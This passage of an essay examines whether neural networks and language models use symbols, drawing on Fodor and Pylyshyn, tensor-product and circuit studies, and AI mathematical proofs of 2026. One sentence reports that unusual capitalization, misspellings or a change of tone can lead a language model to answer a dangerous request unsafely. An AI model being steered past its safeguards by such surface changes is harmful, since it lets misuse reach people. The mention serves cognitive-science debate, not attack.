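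McCoy and colleagues look for tensor products in trained models. Their method requires the researcher to specify the roles in advance, so an equation with enough adjustable numbers might fit a network that has no tensor product structure. Several of their results make this unlikely.

Unsuitable roles fit badly, even when there are many of them. In small networks that manipulate lists of letters, the best fit came from 21 roles that gave each letter's position counted from both ends. Roles based on the neighbouring letters fit worse, although there were 729 of them.

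McCoy and colleagues also left certain combinations, such as the letter C in third position, out of the data when fitting the equation, then tested it on them. If a network stored "C in third position" as a single unanalysed item, the equation could do no better than chance, which is one in six when there are three such items to place. It did much better than chance for almost every network. For the language model GPT-OSS-20b, it did so on five of six tasks, all but arithmetic.

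Finally, they used the equation to make 31 kinds of change to GPT-OSS's internal states while it worked on arithmetic, logic, code and sentences. On average, the model's output changed as intended 90.3% of the time. Exchanging two numbers in a calculation worked 97.8% of the time, and moving a phrase such as "near the gardener" from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 89.2% of the time. These changes alter which item has which role, which the changes in the experiments with Alice and France did not.

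A good fit does not identify exactly which roles a network uses. For example, an equation that counts positions from both ends can also fit a network that counts from only one end.

### Are the parts present in the whole?

All these mechanisms respond to form to some extent, but Fodor and Pylyshyn also required a representation to contain its parts. A transformer has a separate set of activations for every token, so it has one state for "John" and another for "Mary" as long as "John loves Mary" is in its input. In this sense, the parts are as separate as symbols on different squares of a tape.

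A word's role is less localised than its identity. McCoy and colleagues found that changing the states at a word's own position was almost enough to make GPT-OSS treat it as another word, but they also had to change the states of other words to give it a different role. By contrast, the structure of an expression on a tape is the arrangement of its symbols.

Models also combine a whole sentence into a single state. McCoy and colleagues took the state at the full stop after sentences such as "The captain helped the baker" and trained a second network to reconstruct the sentence from it. The network reconstructed simple sentences correctly every time for all seven language models they tested. The state therefore encodes who helped whom, but a sum of tensor products fits it, and that sum contains no separate token of "captain".

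The second network could reconstruct only 71% of more complex sentences from the states in GPT-OSS's middle layer. It reconstructed 96% when given the equation's version of the same states, although it had not been trained on these versions. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real states are noisy versions of a symbolic structure.

Van Gelder would not call the parts of such a state symbols, because the state contains no separate token of "captain", but Aydede could, because the interventions are good evidence that GPT-OSS uses this kind of structure in the tasks tested.

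### When the wording changes

A circuit is the set of components and connections a network uses to perform a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined the circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using 1,000 sentences. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on the sentence's template. They overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. If the process responded only to form, we might have expected the same circuit to handle every sentence of the relevant form.

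Two circuits can carry out the same steps with different components, just as two copies of a program can run in different parts of a computer's memory. Different circuits therefore do not prove that a model lacks symbols. But they weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that abilities occur together because a single operation handles everything of the same form. If a model has separate circuits for two wordings, something about its training must explain why it can handle both.

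Training may also explain why networks that represent structure so well have often failed to generalise to new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop structured representations only for combinations it has encountered. They compare this to word2vec, an early method that learned a separate vector for every word. Its vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" fitted together roughly as

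king − man + woman = queen,

but if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, nothing would have given it the right vector. The test with missing combinations does not rule this out, because McCoy and colleagues withheld those combinations only from their equation and not from the networks' own training.

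## Does the success of language models show that symbols are unnecessary?

Researchers only partly understand how language models represent structure, but the models' abilities already matter to the dispute, because Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from people's abilities that the mind uses symbols. If networks can do the same things, that inference may fail, as Griffiths and colleagues argue it does.

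### The argument from what networks can do

Three of the abilities that people have used as evidence for symbols are combining familiar elements, producing new structures and learning from a few examples. The last depends on inductive biases, the assumptions that make a learner prefer one solution to others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a learner hears that "1,2 → 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. A learner who thinks of the number line might guess "3,4 → 5", while one who looks for matching characters might guess "3,4 → 3". Until recently, only models with symbolic representations reproduced human inductive biases.

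The argument has these steps:

1. The main evidence that human thought operates on symbols has been that people have these three abilities.
2. Neural networks now show comparable abilities when we judge them by the standards we apply to people.
3. The representations and processes of these networks are not symbolic.
4. If systems with and without symbols both show an ability, the ability is not evidence that a mind uses symbols.
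5. Therefore, these abilities no longer support the view that human thought operates on symbols.

The conclusion is about Marr's algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues keep a role for symbols at the computational level, because all these networks learned from data that symbolic systems generate, such as language, code and mathematics. A grammar can describe the problem a learner has to solve even if the learner only approximates the solution.

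The conclusion removes a reason for believing in symbols but does not show that they are unnecessary. Griffiths and colleagues ask their opponents for new evidence. The third step is crucial because refuting the claim that productive processing needs symbols would require a productive system that really has none.

Griffiths and colleagues admit that networks still fall short of people. Unusual capitalization, a misspelling or a change of tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request unsafely. They call this "more piecemeal than systematic". Common patterns in the training data can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Image models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, or fail when a combination is rare. But people aren't perfectly systematic either. For example, knowledge of the world affects how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid.

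### What models can do in late 2026

The evidence for the second step has become much stronger since 2025, especially in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

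One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. The model proved in 199 pages that none has a real part above 7/8. The model's main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible, so the proof was partly a new combination of familiar elements.

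The following month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof therefore also shows what models can do in programming.

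The models cannot have copied these results from their training data if nobody had proved them before. A long proof also applies the same definitions repeatedly to new objects, and it is hard to see how a system with 74 unrelated thoughts, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's punctate mind, could write one.

Still, proofs are better evidence of productivity than of systematicity. A model might take a certain step correctly only half the time, for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. If its attempts are independent and something detects the failures, ten attempts will produce at least one correct step 99.9% of the time, and the finished proof won't show the failures. To test for systematicity, we have to compare a model's performance on problems that differ only in arrangement, wording or other irrelevant details.

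The results of such comparisons are mixed. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that language models were as good as people at reasoning by analogy, which requires matching relations between different sets of items. But GPT-5.2 kept failing at a few moves of Checker Jumping even though its prompt included the general strategy. That model is older than the one behind the October proofs, so the newest models may perform more uniformly.

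### Models learn from symbol users

People who use symbols wrote the text, programs and proofs that the models learned from, so the models' success might depend on those people's use of symbols. The simplest version of this objection is that a model may have seen the answer. This became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on related problems with Alpöge, asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts he had entered into the company's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer his question about training.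 Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research. In any case, leaked drafts are unlikely to explain results on hundreds of problems across most areas of mathematics.

A more serious version concerns the structure of the data. The people who wrote the training text could all think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, and their sentences reflect this. A network that imitates them well enough will seem systematic too. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks have shown humanlike abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems.

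But people also learn from symbol users. In *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks*, McClelland suggests that to match pioneering scientists, networks must learn to use tools of thought that people invented, much as students do in advanced education. Children learn to speak from adults who are already systematic. If a child who learns an ability this way still counts as having it, a network should too.

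This reply applies to everyone who grows up among speakers of a language. It doesn't explain how language became systematic, since the earliest speakers had no systematic language to learn from. They may have had symbols in their heads, as the classical view implies, or language may have become more regular as each generation learned it from the last. We can't tell which happened from a model trained on trillions of words of already systematic language.

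The objection also confuses two kinds of symbol. Words on a page are public symbols, and both sides agree that these exist. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about representations inside the mind. Even if a network could learn relational structure only from written symbols, that would not show that the network had symbols inside it.

### Similar behaviour, different mechanisms

Woydt and colleagues warn that networks and people may behave similarly but work in fundamentally different ways. The same laws of aerodynamics apply to aeroplanes and birds, but we can't learn how feathers work by taking an aeroplane apart. In the same way, we might learn nothing about the human mind from a language model's success.

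This is true, but Griffiths and colleagues don't assume that people and models work alike. Their argument relies on the same gap between behaviour and mechanism. If we can't infer a network's mechanism from its behaviour, we can't infer symbols from human behaviour either, so the objection weakens the classical argument as much as it weakens the reply.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can avoid this by asking for more than human-like abilities. They want the best explanation of human thought, so a network is a serious rival only if it could explain how people think, given how they learn and what mistakes they make. Goodale and Mascarenhas go further and ask for an explanation of why all human minds are systematic.

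Researchers then need a much finer comparison of people and networks. Griffiths and colleagues want them to use tasks unlike those in the training data, and to look at error patterns, reaction times and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues collected some evidence of this sort for a language of thought. For instance, people take longer to reject "penguins fly" after premises that entail it. If networks gave the right answers but showed no similar effect, this could be the new evidence for symbols that Griffiths and colleagues ask for. If networks showed the effect without having symbols, the effect in people would be much weaker evidence for a language of thought.

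### Have the models learned symbols?

A defender of the classical view can accept that the models have all the abilities they appear to have, but reject the third step of the argument. Training may have produced symbols inside the models, and those symbols may explain the models' success. That success would then support Fodor and Pylyshyn, who always allowed that a network can implement a symbol system.

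Marcus made a related point in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a reply in Noema magazine to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning. They had argued that networks can learn to manipulate symbols, so engineers don't need to add special machinery. Marcus answered that how a system develops is a different question from how it works, and that a network that has learned to manipulate symbols still manipulates them.

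Griffiths and colleagues think networks might simply implement traditional symbol systems, or might work so differently that psychologists should stop using symbols in their theories, but that the truth is probably in between. Allowing the first possibility is a larger concession than it looks. If every network with the relevant abilities turned out to implement symbols, we would have no example of those abilities without symbols, and the abilities would still be evidence for symbols in people. Whether the success of language models shows that symbols are unnecessary therefore depends on what researchers find inside the models.

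So far researchers have found internal states that work much like variables and roles, but these states often retain information about particular words, and models may use different methods for sentences of the same form. Griffiths and colleagues give another example, a circuit that helps a model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its components detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one, "Mary". The circuit breaks down when the syntax changes slightly, whereas an exact implementation of a general rule would keep working. But researchers have also found that models reuse some circuits in other tasks and languages, so these mechanisms aren't tied to single sentences.

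The implementation objection is legitimate as long as its defenders support it with findings like these. If they attributed symbols to a model merely because it succeeds, no network could count against their view. Even if the models do have symbols, nobody built them in. This would fit the claim that symbols are necessary but weaken the idea that a mind must start with a symbolic architecture to end up with one.

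### How much language does a child need?

Large language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person learns a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million, so the models use at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on only as many words as a child hears are much less impressive. Researchers have also trained networks on video recorded from a child's-eye view, but these networks do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

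One explanation is that children start with better inductive biases. Babies seem to be born ready to track objects and look for causes, for instance. If they also preferred rules that combine symbols, they would have far fewer possibilities to consider. Programs that search for symbolic rules can learn some concepts from a handful of examples, which standard networks trained from scratch struggle to do.

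Griffiths and colleagues reply that a network can acquire such biases before it starts learning a language. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) trained a network on many artificial languages to find starting weights that make further languages easy to learn. The network could then learn a new artificial language from a few examples. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, it also showed some advantage with deeply nested structures when it later learned English. One might compare the first stage of training to evolution, which also prepares a child to learn.

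Goodale and his colleagues doubt that this method gives a network general expectations. They think it may instead provide particular mechanisms, such as a counter, which would help with nesting but not with everything a child learns. The artificial languages also came from symbolic grammars, so the experiment shows that a network can absorb a bias towards symbolic patterns, but it does not show where children get theirs.

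The difference in data is a strong reason to doubt that language models learn as children do. It doesn't show that the models need more data because they lack symbols, since children might learn faster for other reasons, such as their ability to track objects or hearing people talk about what they can see. It also has little bearing on whether productive processing requires symbols, because a network that needs far more data than a child to learn a skill still has the skill once it has learned it.

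### Networks that use symbolic tools

Some of the most capable systems, called hybrid or neurosymbolic, combine a network with a conventional program. The network may run code, call a solver or send a proof to a checker. Lean's proof checker, for example, is about as Classical as a machine can be. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine, it responds only to form, and it accepts a step only if the rules allow a step of that form.

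Marcus regards these systems as a victory for symbols. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he discusses the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found that it centres on a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he calls classical symbolic AI. He says the same of any model that runs code, and describes the trend as "massive vindication". Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning and that scaling alone will not solve this.

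Marcus (2026) takes a similar view of the Riemann proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already formalised. He doubts that the method will transfer to fields such as biology or business, where no program can check an answer. Alpöge's own account, reported by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), gives Claude a larger part. He says that he set the direction and that Claude proposed the key chain of steps.

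Evidence from systems without such tools also complicates Marcus's view. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model took the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, under the contestants' time limits and without internet access or mathematical software. Scientific American reports that three former medallists graded its proofs and that only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a hybrid system that used Claude Opus 4.5 and Lean to attempt the Putnam, a contest for university students. The table compares these results with the two most famous proofs of 2026.

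| Task | Result | Use of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | 35 of 42 points | None |
| Putnam contest, 2025 | All 12 problems solved | Wrote the proofs in Lean |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Solved in about 88 hours | Formalised the proof in a further 17 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved over several months, with a mathematician | Published the proof only in Lean |

The Olympiad result shows that a network can write difficult proofs without calling a symbolic program. We can't tell from the table how much Lean adds, because the tasks and models differ. In the Navier–Stokes case, though, OpenAI's agents found their solution before the final formalisation confirmed it. Similarly, only 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof.

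A model that works without tools may still get help from symbols. Griffiths and colleagues note that developers use symbolic checkers to train models to reason, so a model may have learned from a checker that it no longer needs. The model also writes out its reasoning in words and formulas, which serve as an external memory.

Symbolic tools make the clearest difference to reliability. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in advanced mathematics. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof would fill about 60,000 pages as ordinary text. Readers could hardly check that by hand. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how programs checked it in a day.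 Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several checkers went through the proof itself. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

A symbolic component can also reduce the computation a system needs. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a hybrid built by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used almost 100 times less energy than its competitor. He adds that they built the hybrid for one purpose and that hybrids are not a panacea.

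These are good reasons for engineers to combine networks with symbolic programs, but they are weak evidence about how minds work. People also use notation, calculators and proof checkers, largely because they make mistakes when they reason without them. We would expect this if the mind were a network that had learned to use external symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn can explain it equally well by saying that the mind has its own symbols but too little memory. Claude Code doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because any agent needs a conventional program to pass commands and files between the model and the computer, however the model works.
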